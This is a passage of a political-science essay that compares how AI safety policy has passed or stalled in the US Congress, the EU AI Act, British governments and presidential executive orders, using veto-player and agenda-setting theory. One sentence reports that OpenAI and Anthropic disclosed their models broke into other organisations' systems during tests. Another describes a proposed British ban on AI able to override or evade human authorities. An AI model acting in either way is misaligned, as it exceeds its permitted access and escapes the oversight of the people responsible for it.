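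The most developed proposal on frontier models began as a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that it would have covered companies with revenue above $500 million that had trained a frontier model. The draft would also have preempted state laws on model development for three years. Business software groups supported it, but the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

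Trahan and Obernolte then revised the part on frontier models. According to Capitol Releases, they narrowed the preemption and strengthened the auditing and reporting rules over seven weeks of consultation, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version. This was softening in Kingdon's sense, except that the proposal became stricter on audits. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the revised version on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

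The bill would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a company's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. By November the bill had eleven co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

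Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that after the midterms Trahan began to rework the bill and considered going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. It would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

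The spatial model explains Trahan's choice and suggests a possible drawback. In the Congress of 2025–26, a bill needed the consent of Republican leaders to reach the House floor, so she needed a Republican co-author. From January, a Democratic majority can pass a stricter bill in the House without him. The bill will still need four Republican senators and the president's signature, and it is less likely to get them if a Republican specialist in AI refuses to sponsor it. Trahan might still pass a strict bill as an opening bid, then accept a weaker one in negotiation with the Senate.

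The FRONTIER Act had not come to a vote by early December, so neither a filibuster nor a veto had stopped it. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on the combined package in December. Krehbiel could reply that leaders don't spend floor time on bills they expect to fail later. But there would also be no vote if the majority didn't want the law, and Republican leaders had concentrated on supporting innovation. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins offer a better account of this stage in *Setting the Agenda* (2005). They argue that a majority party's leaders block floor votes on bills that most of their members oppose, which gives the party an informal veto.

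In January 2027, that veto passes to Democrats while the president stays in office. If frontier-model bills then pass the House but fail in the Senate or are vetoed by Trump, the pivotal voters will have been a real obstacle. If the bills still never reach the House floor, the cause is more likely to be disputes within the House, either between committees or among Democrats. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats were already split in June between compromising with Republicans and pursuing sweeping regulation.

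### Committees and their territory

Before a bill reaches the floor, it normally goes to every committee whose subjects it touches. AI touches so many subjects that a comprehensive bill can go to an unusual number of committees, each of which can hold it up. *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), a page on the unofficial site Congress Docket, lists twelve committees for a September 2025 bill on a national AI framework. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have gone to as many as eight, so they divided it into eleven bills. Saxena reports that in July the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Frontier safety went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

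Splitting a bill reduces the number of committees that must approve each part, but it also removes bargains between members. A member who cares about AI training for teachers no longer has to support safety audits to get it. Obernolte planned to recombine the pieces before a floor vote, which would have restored those bargains after the committees had finished.

Several senators want a dedicated body instead. In September 2026, Ben Ray Luján asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan select committee, arguing that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper pressed for a similar panel while both candidates for Democratic leader wanted his vote. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, supported a joint committee of the two chambers but lost on 1 December to Schumer, who had not said where he stood on the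 idea.

Much of the resistance comes from lawmakers whose committees would lose jurisdiction. Some incoming House chairs lobbied against a select panel for this reason, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said a plan to take the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV, though he also hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk. Ron Wyden, the Democrat due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted details. Chairs of both parties can object to the same reform while favouring legislation on the subject.

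A select committee would help only if it could do more than advise. Select committees usually hold hearings and write reports, while standing committees keep the power to send bills to the floor. Luján said his panel would complement existing committees, but his letter did not define its jurisdiction. An advisory panel could build expertise and draw attention, as the task force and working group did, but every bill would need the same approvals as before. In the House, the decision will probably come in January, when members adopt the rules that formally create any select committees, as National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* explains.

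The old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the stronger powers that Luján did not request, including the right to report bills to both chambers. It could act quickly because it had few rivals, and for the same reason critics of nuclear power found it hard to be heard. A joint committee on AI with equal powers might shorten the path for a safety law, but it would also give whoever controlled the committee more power to block later safety proposals.

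### The annual defence bill

Supporters of a stalled proposal can attach it to a bill that Congress will pass anyway. The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year, is a favourite because Congress has passed one annually since the early 1960s. Legislators who dislike the addition have to weigh it against losing the rest of the bill, so in Tsebelis's terms the package enlarges the winset.

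The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, one of the main federal statutes on AI, became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the defence bill for that fiscal year. Trump had vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to the AI provisions, and both chambers overrode him, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The act required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it published in 2023. This is a rare case of an AI measure surviving a veto, and its survival had very little to do with how many members would have supported it alone.

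The method doesn't work for every provision. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill, and the moratorium's supporters then failed to add preemption to the fiscal 2026 defence bill, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts. When enough members object to a provision, it threatens the whole package, so the bill's managers drop it.

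In late 2026 members of both parties tried to add export controls on AI chips to the next defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that both the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House supported adding chip restrictions. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Such a ban is closer to the usual business of a defence bill than audits of American developers would be. Using defence bills may therefore favour safety ideas that legislators can present as national security, and civilian oversight may need a separate bill.

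### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

A European Union law also needs several consents. The European Commission, the Union's executive, drafts a proposal. The European Parliament, elected by voters, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, then amend it, and both must agree on one text. Representatives of the three institutions usually settle the final version in private meetings called trilogues.

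The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no special duties for general-purpose models. It regulated AI by intended use, banning a few uses, setting stricter rules for high-risk ones such as recruitment, and imposing light duties or none on the rest. A model that can write a poem or screen job applicants has no single intended use. The proposal would have placed most obligations on whoever turned such a model into a high-risk product, leaving its original developer largely outside the rules.

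Governments began to change this in the Council. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, circulated a text with duties for developers of general-purpose systems. The position ministers adopted on 6 December 2022 would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes, and left the details to a later Commission act. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so its release cannot be why the Council took up the subject.

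It may explain why Parliament went further. In June 2023 members voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a position that placed duties directly on developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test their models and document them. This move from regulating uses to regulating the models themselves was at least a second-order change in Hall's terms, and it came when the bill was halfway through the procedure.

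By October the negotiators were considering a tiered system, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected. They proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties, while binding law covered how AI was used. Two promising developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had warned that the rules could hurt European firms trying to catch up with American ones.

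France, Germany and Italy had great influence but no veto. Under qualified majority voting, a text normally passes the Council with the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the Union's population. The three countries had about 47% of the population, more than the 35% needed to block a text. But a blocking minority must also include at least four states, which prevents three large ones from stopping the rest. The three governments were therefore one short. They could still hope to recruit a fourth, and the Council prefers to avoid outvoting its largest members, so it had to take their objection seriously.

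After three days of talks, the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that kept binding duties. All developers of general-purpose models would have to provide technical documentation, adopt a policy on copyright and summarise their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Those whose models posed "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate and test them, reduce serious risks, report major incidents and protect them from theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations. The deal gave the three governments part of what they had asked for by letting developers follow codes of practice to show that they comply.

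National ambassadors approved the text unanimously in February 2024, and Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46. The duties on models began to apply in August 2025, a little over four years after the April 2021 proposal and less than three years after ministers first agreed a position on general-purpose systems.

### Why the Union legislated and Congress did not

The Union debated a single proposal because only the Commission can formally propose most EU laws, and the Council needs unanimity to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes. In Congress, any member can introduce a bill, and dozens have. In autumn 2026 members could choose between the FRONTIER Act, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, Lieu's kill-switch bill and several others. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one of the others, a bill from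 Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. Some of these bills overlap, but each has its own sponsors, committees and definitions. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in December on which ideas should go into a final law.

The Commission's monopoly explains why there was a text to which the Council and Parliament could add the model duties, but it does not explain the duties themselves, which the Commission had left out. By November 2023 that text had been under negotiation for more than two years, and governments and members of Parliament wanted its other provisions. Even a government that disliked the model rules would have given up a lot by blocking the entire Act to stop them. The rules for general-purpose models could therefore pass as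 part of the AI Act, much as added provisions pass as part of the American defence bill. Congress had no comparable AI bill under way when interest rose in 2023.

Voting rules mattered as well. If the Council had required unanimity, France alone could have held out for codes of conduct. If the Senate could end debate with a simple majority, a Democratic bill would need no Republican votes there in 2027, although Trump could still veto it. No one in the EU procedure has quite the same veto power.

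The European Parliament elected in 2019 was due to hold its last sessions in April 2024, before the June elections. Negotiators feared that a delay into the new term would reopen settled questions. Congress has a stricter deadline, because all unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, yet it has not passed a frontier-model law. A deadline seems to help only when a nearly finished text is at risk, because a bill still waiting for its first hearing just has to start again.

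Committee disputes also occur outside Congress. The European Parliament took until December 2021 to settle which of its committees would lead on the AI Act, and then gave the task jointly to two of them. Parliament lost several months to the dispute, but the proposal survived because the Council was already working on the same text and Parliament's leaders could impose a settlement.

Economic interests offer a competing explanation. The largest developers are American, so European legislators could regulate them with less harm to their own industries. The November dispute supports this, since two of the three objecting governments had prominent developers to protect. But if those interests had been decisive, the largest economies in the Union would have got voluntary codes instead of binding duties. The four-state rule helps explain why their objection was not enough, even if economic interests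 explain who objected. One law cannot show whether Europe would have acted at all if it had a developer like OpenAI.

### What the count of veto players misses

An American statute needs the House, the Senate and the president, and an EU law needs the Commission, Parliament and the Council, so the two systems look much alike when institutions are counted. The EU looks far more resistant to change when individual governments are counted, since the Council alone has 27. Even so, the EU legislated first, and its law covered the type of model that its original proposal had left out.

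Tsebelis's full theory holds up better here than a simple count of veto players, because it has always included preferences, voting rules and agenda-setting. The Council decides by qualified majority, so individual governments had no veto, and many of the 27 held positions between those of others, so their consent added little difficulty. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Steffen Ganghof (2003) identifies a drawback of this flexibility: researchers must decide who counts as a veto player and what each one wants, and, as with policy windows, it is tempting to infer the answers from the outcome. For example, a committee chair looks like a veto player when a bill dies in committee, but like a minor obstacle when leaders push it through.

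Many of the key players' positions for Congress in 2027 are already on record, as are the bills that could carry AI safety measures. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits have some support from both large developers and safety advocates. Cruz says he wants agreement on catastrophic risk, and Trump has endorsed kill switches. If a law passes, it will most likely contain these measures and will probably be attached to a larger bill. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence or a licence requirement for every frontier model would have to win over at least eleven Republican senators or the president.

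Whether the need for many consents protects a law once it has passed is easier to test in the European Union, because it has already passed the AI Act. Repealing the Act's duties on AI models would require the Commission, Parliament and the Council to take part, and the governments that preferred codes of conduct would need a qualified majority in the Council. Postponing the duties would require the same consents, but the Union did agree in 2026 to postpone other parts of the Act.

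## Executives: fast adoption and fast reversal

A president or prime minister can act without most of these consents by keeping to decisions the office already allows. A safety idea can then enter policy within weeks, but the next holder of the office can usually remove it just as quickly.

### Acting alone

A head of government can raise an issue by giving a speech or calling a meeting, without waiting for a committee to schedule a hearing. She can assign officials to it or hire outsiders, as Roosevelt did in the 1930s. Departments often have some money the legislature has approved in general terms, which may be enough to start a small team. Older statutes may also give the executive powers that legislators intended for quite different purposes.

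A head of government cannot spend money that the legislature has refused, and needs legal authority to impose duties on private companies. In the United States, as the Cato Institute explains, an executive order must rest on the president's constitutional powers or on authority Congress has delegated by statute.

The three-player example shows why it is useful for a president to act alone. The president, senate and house preferred levels of state control over AI of 30, 50 and 60, and with policy at 35 they could not agree on any new law. Suppose that existing statutes let the president choose any level from 20 to 40 by order, and he sets policy at 30. Both chambers would rather return to 35, but he can veto their bill, so his order stands unless they override him. In *Power without Persuasion* (2003), William Howell builds a theory of presidential influence on this advantage of moving first.

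The next president prefers a level of 5. He moves policy to 20, the lowest level the statutes permit, and can defend it with his veto. The political scientist Sharece Thrower notes in the Yale Journal on Regulation that presidents can amend or revoke earlier orders simply by issuing new ones.

### Britain from March to November 2023

Rishi Sunak had been prime minister for five months when his government published its white paper on AI regulation. Policy then moved quickly:

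| Date in 2023 | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | White paper asks existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, with no new law for the time being |
| 24 April | Government announces a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; their joint statement mentions "existential threats" |
| 7 June | Sunak announces an international summit on AI safety |
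| 18 June | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, becomes chair of the taskforce |
| September | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 26 October | Sunak gives a speech on AI risks and announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |

Parliament did not have to vote on any of these steps. Ministers started the taskforce with money they already controlled, and its chair reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. They originally wanted it to develop British capabilities and encourage adoption as well as work on safety. Over the summer it recruited researchers and concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities. By September, the money budgeted in April was paying for a somewhat different idea, so it is debatable when that idea entered policy.

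Sunak's October speech covered weapons, cyberattacks, possible human extinction and new spending on computing power. Gill (2023) observed in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* that Sunak was organising an international response before Britain had settled its own regulatory position. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks, and a smaller group of governments reached an agreement with developers on testing models. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill judged that the results were near the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier.

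The powers of the office explain the speed of Sunak's policy better than its direction. Any prime minister could have called a summit, and in March Sunak had used the same powers to issue a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. Some of the choices were personal. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit, describes the invitation to China as the prime minister's own "very big call". Gill thought Sunak might want a legacy, with perhaps less than a year left in office, but also that he meant what he said about the risks, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes.

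That does not quite show that a believer happened to gain power, the first of Parsons's four patterns. Sunak was enthusiastic about technology before he became prime minister, but his prominent warnings about extreme risks date from 2023. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, and leading researchers and executives were issuing warnings of their own. Boris Johnson's government had already said, in the National AI Strategy of September 2021, that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. At most, this evidence suggests that Sunak was unusually receptive at a time when outside events were making the subject urgent.

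Labour's victory in July 2024 partly tested how much depended on Sunak. The new government kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of Sunak's computing projects, saying his government had not budgeted for them, and it revived a planned Edinburgh supercomputer only the following year. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, regards this and the institute's new name as signs that Britain was turning away from safety. She also credits the 2023 initiative with an international scientific report and a continuing series of summits. Other countries can continue both whatever a British government decides.

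### Biden's Executive Order 14110

The White House also began with voluntary measures, obtaining commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 that included testing their models before release. President Biden then wanted to impose duties on developers, but Republicans controlled the House and no suitable bill was close to passing. He signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit.

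The executive order's main safety requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models. The companies had to describe their training plans, their safety test results and their measures against theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

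Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. The threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, and no model known at the time had reached it. A lower threshold of 10^23 covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

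Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act of 1950 gave Biden this authority. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that Congress had written the act for concrete supply and production crises and that Biden was using it to regulate. No court had settled the question by the time the order ended.

In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from AI developers. In September the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would require these reports every quarter, but it had not issued a final version when Biden left office. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency that wants to repeal one normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review.

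Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), published in the Federal Register. Biden's order had lasted 448 days. Trump's order cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In March, after the revocation had taken effect, Trump notified the Speaker of the House in a letter printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025). The letter cited the emergency-powers statutes because a separate part of Biden's order had used them to seek reports on foreign customers who trained large models on American cloud services.

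Biden's personal influence is harder to isolate than Sunak's, because his staff worked on the order for months and it gave tasks to dozens of federal bodies. A president who shared his views would probably have kept it, so its survival depended more on the election than on Biden remaining in office.

### How long executive orders last

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) examines presidents' revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. It uses survival analysis to estimate the risk that an order still in force will be revoked in the next period. If 100 orders were in force on 1 January and presidents revoked three during the year, that year's risk would be 3%. The method can also include orders that are still in force when the data end. Thrower relates the risk to fixed characteristics of each order and to political conditions that change after a president signs it.

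*Executive action that lasts*, an article that repeats her analysis and extends it to 2021, finds that reversal is more likely after the White House changes party. Biden's order fits that pattern. But the article also reports that about 75% of all executive orders have never been revoked, so it was unusual for Biden's to last less than 15 months.

The 75% figure makes orders look more durable than they are, because many remain formally in force after they stop having any effect. In 1986 Ronald Reagan issued a single order revoking more than 360 others, which his White House described as obsolete or inactive. That order accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data, and her main effects are weaker when she leaves it out. Counting revocations therefore misses the earlier point at which an order stopped having any effect, and it gives the removal of an obsolete order the same weight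 as the removal of Biden's reporting duty.

Presidents may also be using orders differently now. They issued an average of 46 a year between 1975 and 2024, but Trump issued 217 in the first ten months of his second term. He revoked eleven of Barack Obama's orders when he took office in 2017, compared with 78 orders and memoranda on a single day in 2025. If presidents put more contested policy into orders and revoke more of their predecessors' orders, survival rates from before 2013 will overstate how long new orders last.

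An order can have lasting effects even if a successor revokes it. *Persistent unilateral action* formally models how a president's order can strengthen the interest groups that benefit from it, which weakens later opposition to the policy. An AI reporting duty might work this way if it created a profitable market for outside auditors who then lobbied to keep it. Biden's reporting duty had little time to create such a group. The government's testing body lasted longer, as the Trump administration renamed it but did not close it.

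### The Trump White House, 2025–2026

Trump's second administration at first treated AI rules mainly as an obstacle. On 23 January 2025 he signed an order, published in the Federal Register (2025), directing officials to review everything done under Biden's order and undo whatever stood in the way of American leadership. In its AI Action Plan, released that July, the White House promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security*. An order in December 2025 targeted state AI laws.

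In May 2026 the White House prepared an order on testing advanced models before release and invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it overnight. Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted". Trump cancelled the ceremony and said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to endanger the American lead over China.

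On 2 June Trump signed a text very similar to the May draft. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the May draft. The order also states that nothing in the section covering this arrangement authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) read the shorter period and the licensing clause as signs that the administration wanted to see advanced models without having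 to approve them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. The idea that government should learn about dangerous models early thus returned to a presidential order after an absence of more than 16 months. It may not have persisted in the meantime, since officials could have arrived at a similar idea independently. Biden's order required developers to report their own test results, while Trump's lets federal agencies examine the models themselves, but only if the developer agrees.

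On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, teams to run those controls, an independent committee to supervise the teams, and outside auditors, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable. A separate order the same day made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Anyone dating official mentions of a safety idea will now need to search for both terms.

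Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). Under its charter, it is also to review how companies report breaches and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, which would not require a new statute. The force had adopted the charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026), and it told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

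On 3 December members of the force met the six companies and set dates. By the end of 2026 the companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each will "aim" to have its board committee meet, in wording quoted by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promise, but the government still has no penalty for breaking it.

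In Hall's terms, this is a second-order change at most. The administration added new techniques but still ranked American leadership first, and it opened the June order by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

### One president, two policies

The Constitution, the president and the party in control of Congress were the same in December 2026 as in January 2025, so none of them alone can explain why the White House took up testing and audits. The June order cites new national-security concerns raised by more capable models as one reason. Trump's advisers had also changed. Mondaq's *Executive Order On Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* notes that the order gave central roles to the National Security Agency and the Treasury. By the autumn, prominent researchers were warning of catastrophe, and the midterm elections were close. These developments came too close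 together for their timing to show which mattered most.

The institutional explanation is better at accounting for how the change happened. A few well-placed people could stop the May order by lobbying because only one person had to sign it, and he could sign a revised version within weeks. Opponents of a bill would have had to win over congressional leaders or 41 senators, and once it was blocked, its supporters would have found it much harder to revive. Executive control should therefore produce more frequent policy changes in either direction. Evidence that executive policies on AI last as long as statutes on the same subject would count against this prediction.

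Sacks no longer held the AI post when he helped to delay the order, which also shows that formal office is an imperfect guide to influence. Weir and Skocpol's emphasis on access to decision-makers explains this episode better than a list of the people whose consent the law requires.

### Parliament and Congress

Unlike Biden, Sunak could probably have turned his voluntary arrangements into law. A British government with a majority controls most of the House of Commons timetable, and the House of Lords can usually delay a bill only for about a year. The Conservatives had won a majority of 80 seats in 2019 and still had a comfortable one in 2023. But Sunak said in October that Britain would not rush to regulate. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's bills for the coming session, came five days after the summit and contained no general AI bill.

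Sunak relied on voluntary agreements although he could have passed a law, while Biden, who lacked the votes for one, imposed a binding duty through a statute from 1950. Counting the consents needed to pass a law would lead one to expect the reverse. That count explains why Biden needed an executive order, but Sunak's choice came from his view of regulation. Labour later failed to deliver its promised law despite a much larger majority, which also suggests that power over the legislature is not enough to produce one.

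A British statute would have offered less protection than an American one, because any later government with a majority could repeal it. In this respect it would have been closer to an executive order, though repeal would take longer and involve a public debate. A prime minister's policies can also end between elections, because the governing party can replace its leader. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, lasted 49 days. An American president has a fixed term and is very hard to remove, so an executive policy is fairly safe until the next inauguration unless the president changes his mind.

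When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, Trump will have more reason to act alone. Yet presidents and governors tend to use their unilateral powers less when opponents control the legislature. Thrower's *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers* (Vanderbilt University, 2019) finds that this pattern depends on whether the legislature has the capacity to check the executive. On AI, that capacity will depend partly on whether Congress has enough technical staff to scrutinise what the Super Intelligence Force and the companies report.

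## Parties: pledges, divisions and elections

A head of government usually takes office with a list of promises their party wrote before the election. Parties can affect an AI safety idea by putting it on that list, by uniting their legislators behind it or splitting over it, and by replacing one another in office.

### How often governments keep their promises

The evidence suggests that politicians keep their promises more often than many people expect. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries with what governments then did. Parties that took office fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges at least in part.

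The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later check whether the promised action or outcome had occurred, so "We support fair treatment for all" did not qualify. They then looked for evidence in laws, ministerial decrees, budgets and other records, and classed most pledges as fully, partly or not fulfilled.

An earlier manuscript by Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), which covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns, describes how they checked this coding. Nine researchers marked the pledges in part of a Canadian manifesto, and the average agreement between pairs of researchers was 74%. Seven researchers judged whether governments had fulfilled 40 pledges from eight countries, with average agreement of 93%. The second figure slightly overstates how reliable the coding was, because a specialist on each country had already collected the evidence and the others only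 had to judge it.

| Governing parties | Pledges | At least partly fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 countries | 8,547 | 59% |
| Britain, single-party majorities | 575 | 86% |
| Sweden, single-party minorities | 129 | 87% |
| Sweden, majority coalition | 135 | 68% |

Parties that governed alone were the most likely to fulfill their pledges. For a party in a majority coalition, the odds of fulfilling a pledge were 66% lower than for a party governing alone with a majority, after the researchers allowed for how long governments lasted and for other differences. A reduction of that size would lower an 86% chance of fulfilling a pledge (odds of about 6 to 1) to a 68% chance (about 2 to 1).

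Veto-player theory fits only some of these findings. Coalition partners seem to obstruct each other, but the ideological distance between them made no significant difference. Single-party minority governments also did about as well as single-party majority governments, although they needed opposition votes to pass their bills.

The study gives minor and major promises the same weight, so a country's average is little help in predicting whether its government will keep a particular difficult promise.

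### Labour's promise of an AI law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This would count as a pledge, since anyone can check whether such rules exist. Labour then won a majority of more than 170 seats, and the record of earlier British governments suggested it was likely to keep its word. The King's Speech that July said the government would seek to establish suitable legislation for these developers, but ministers listed no AI bill for the session, so the proposal did not enter policy.

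Ministers kept postponing the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, AI and copyright had already dominated the last stage of a separate data bill, as it passed between the two houses of Parliament. Adding copyright to the AI bill was therefore likely to bring it more opponents.

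By December 2025 some of Labour's own MPs were complaining about the delay. Alex Sobel (2025), in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, blamed it on "competing priorities" and asked his government to honour the manifesto. When a Lords debate turned to AI risks in February 2026, Lord Leong, speaking for the government, stressed its work with other countries and international bodies, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). The bill had still not appeared when a new session of Parliament began in May.

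In July Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's view that AI at first seemed "largely peripheral" to him. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and AI researchers publicly warned of human extinction.

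On 8 September Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. It was a private member's bill, meaning one that a legislator proposes without the government, and it went much further than the manifesto. It would prohibit any AI system capable of seriously damaging national security by overriding or evading human authorities, and would let the state monitor and restrict its "precursors". More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

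Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. MPs consider private members' bills on Fridays, but those low on the list often get no debate, and Sobel's seems to have had none. Six days later Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, led a debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called it the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. An earlier private member's bill on AI, in the House of Lords, had its first reading in March 2025 and went no further.

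Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, kept the government's options open. In a September letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Narayan (2026) said ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The same day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he described more modest measures to Parliament, including a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and a review of how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, could better protect essential services.

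By 30 November Burnham was telling a committee of MPs that the world was near a tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### Why a large majority was not enough

No other party could have stopped Labour from passing the law it had promised. Ministers chose not to introduce it, whatever outside pressures they felt.

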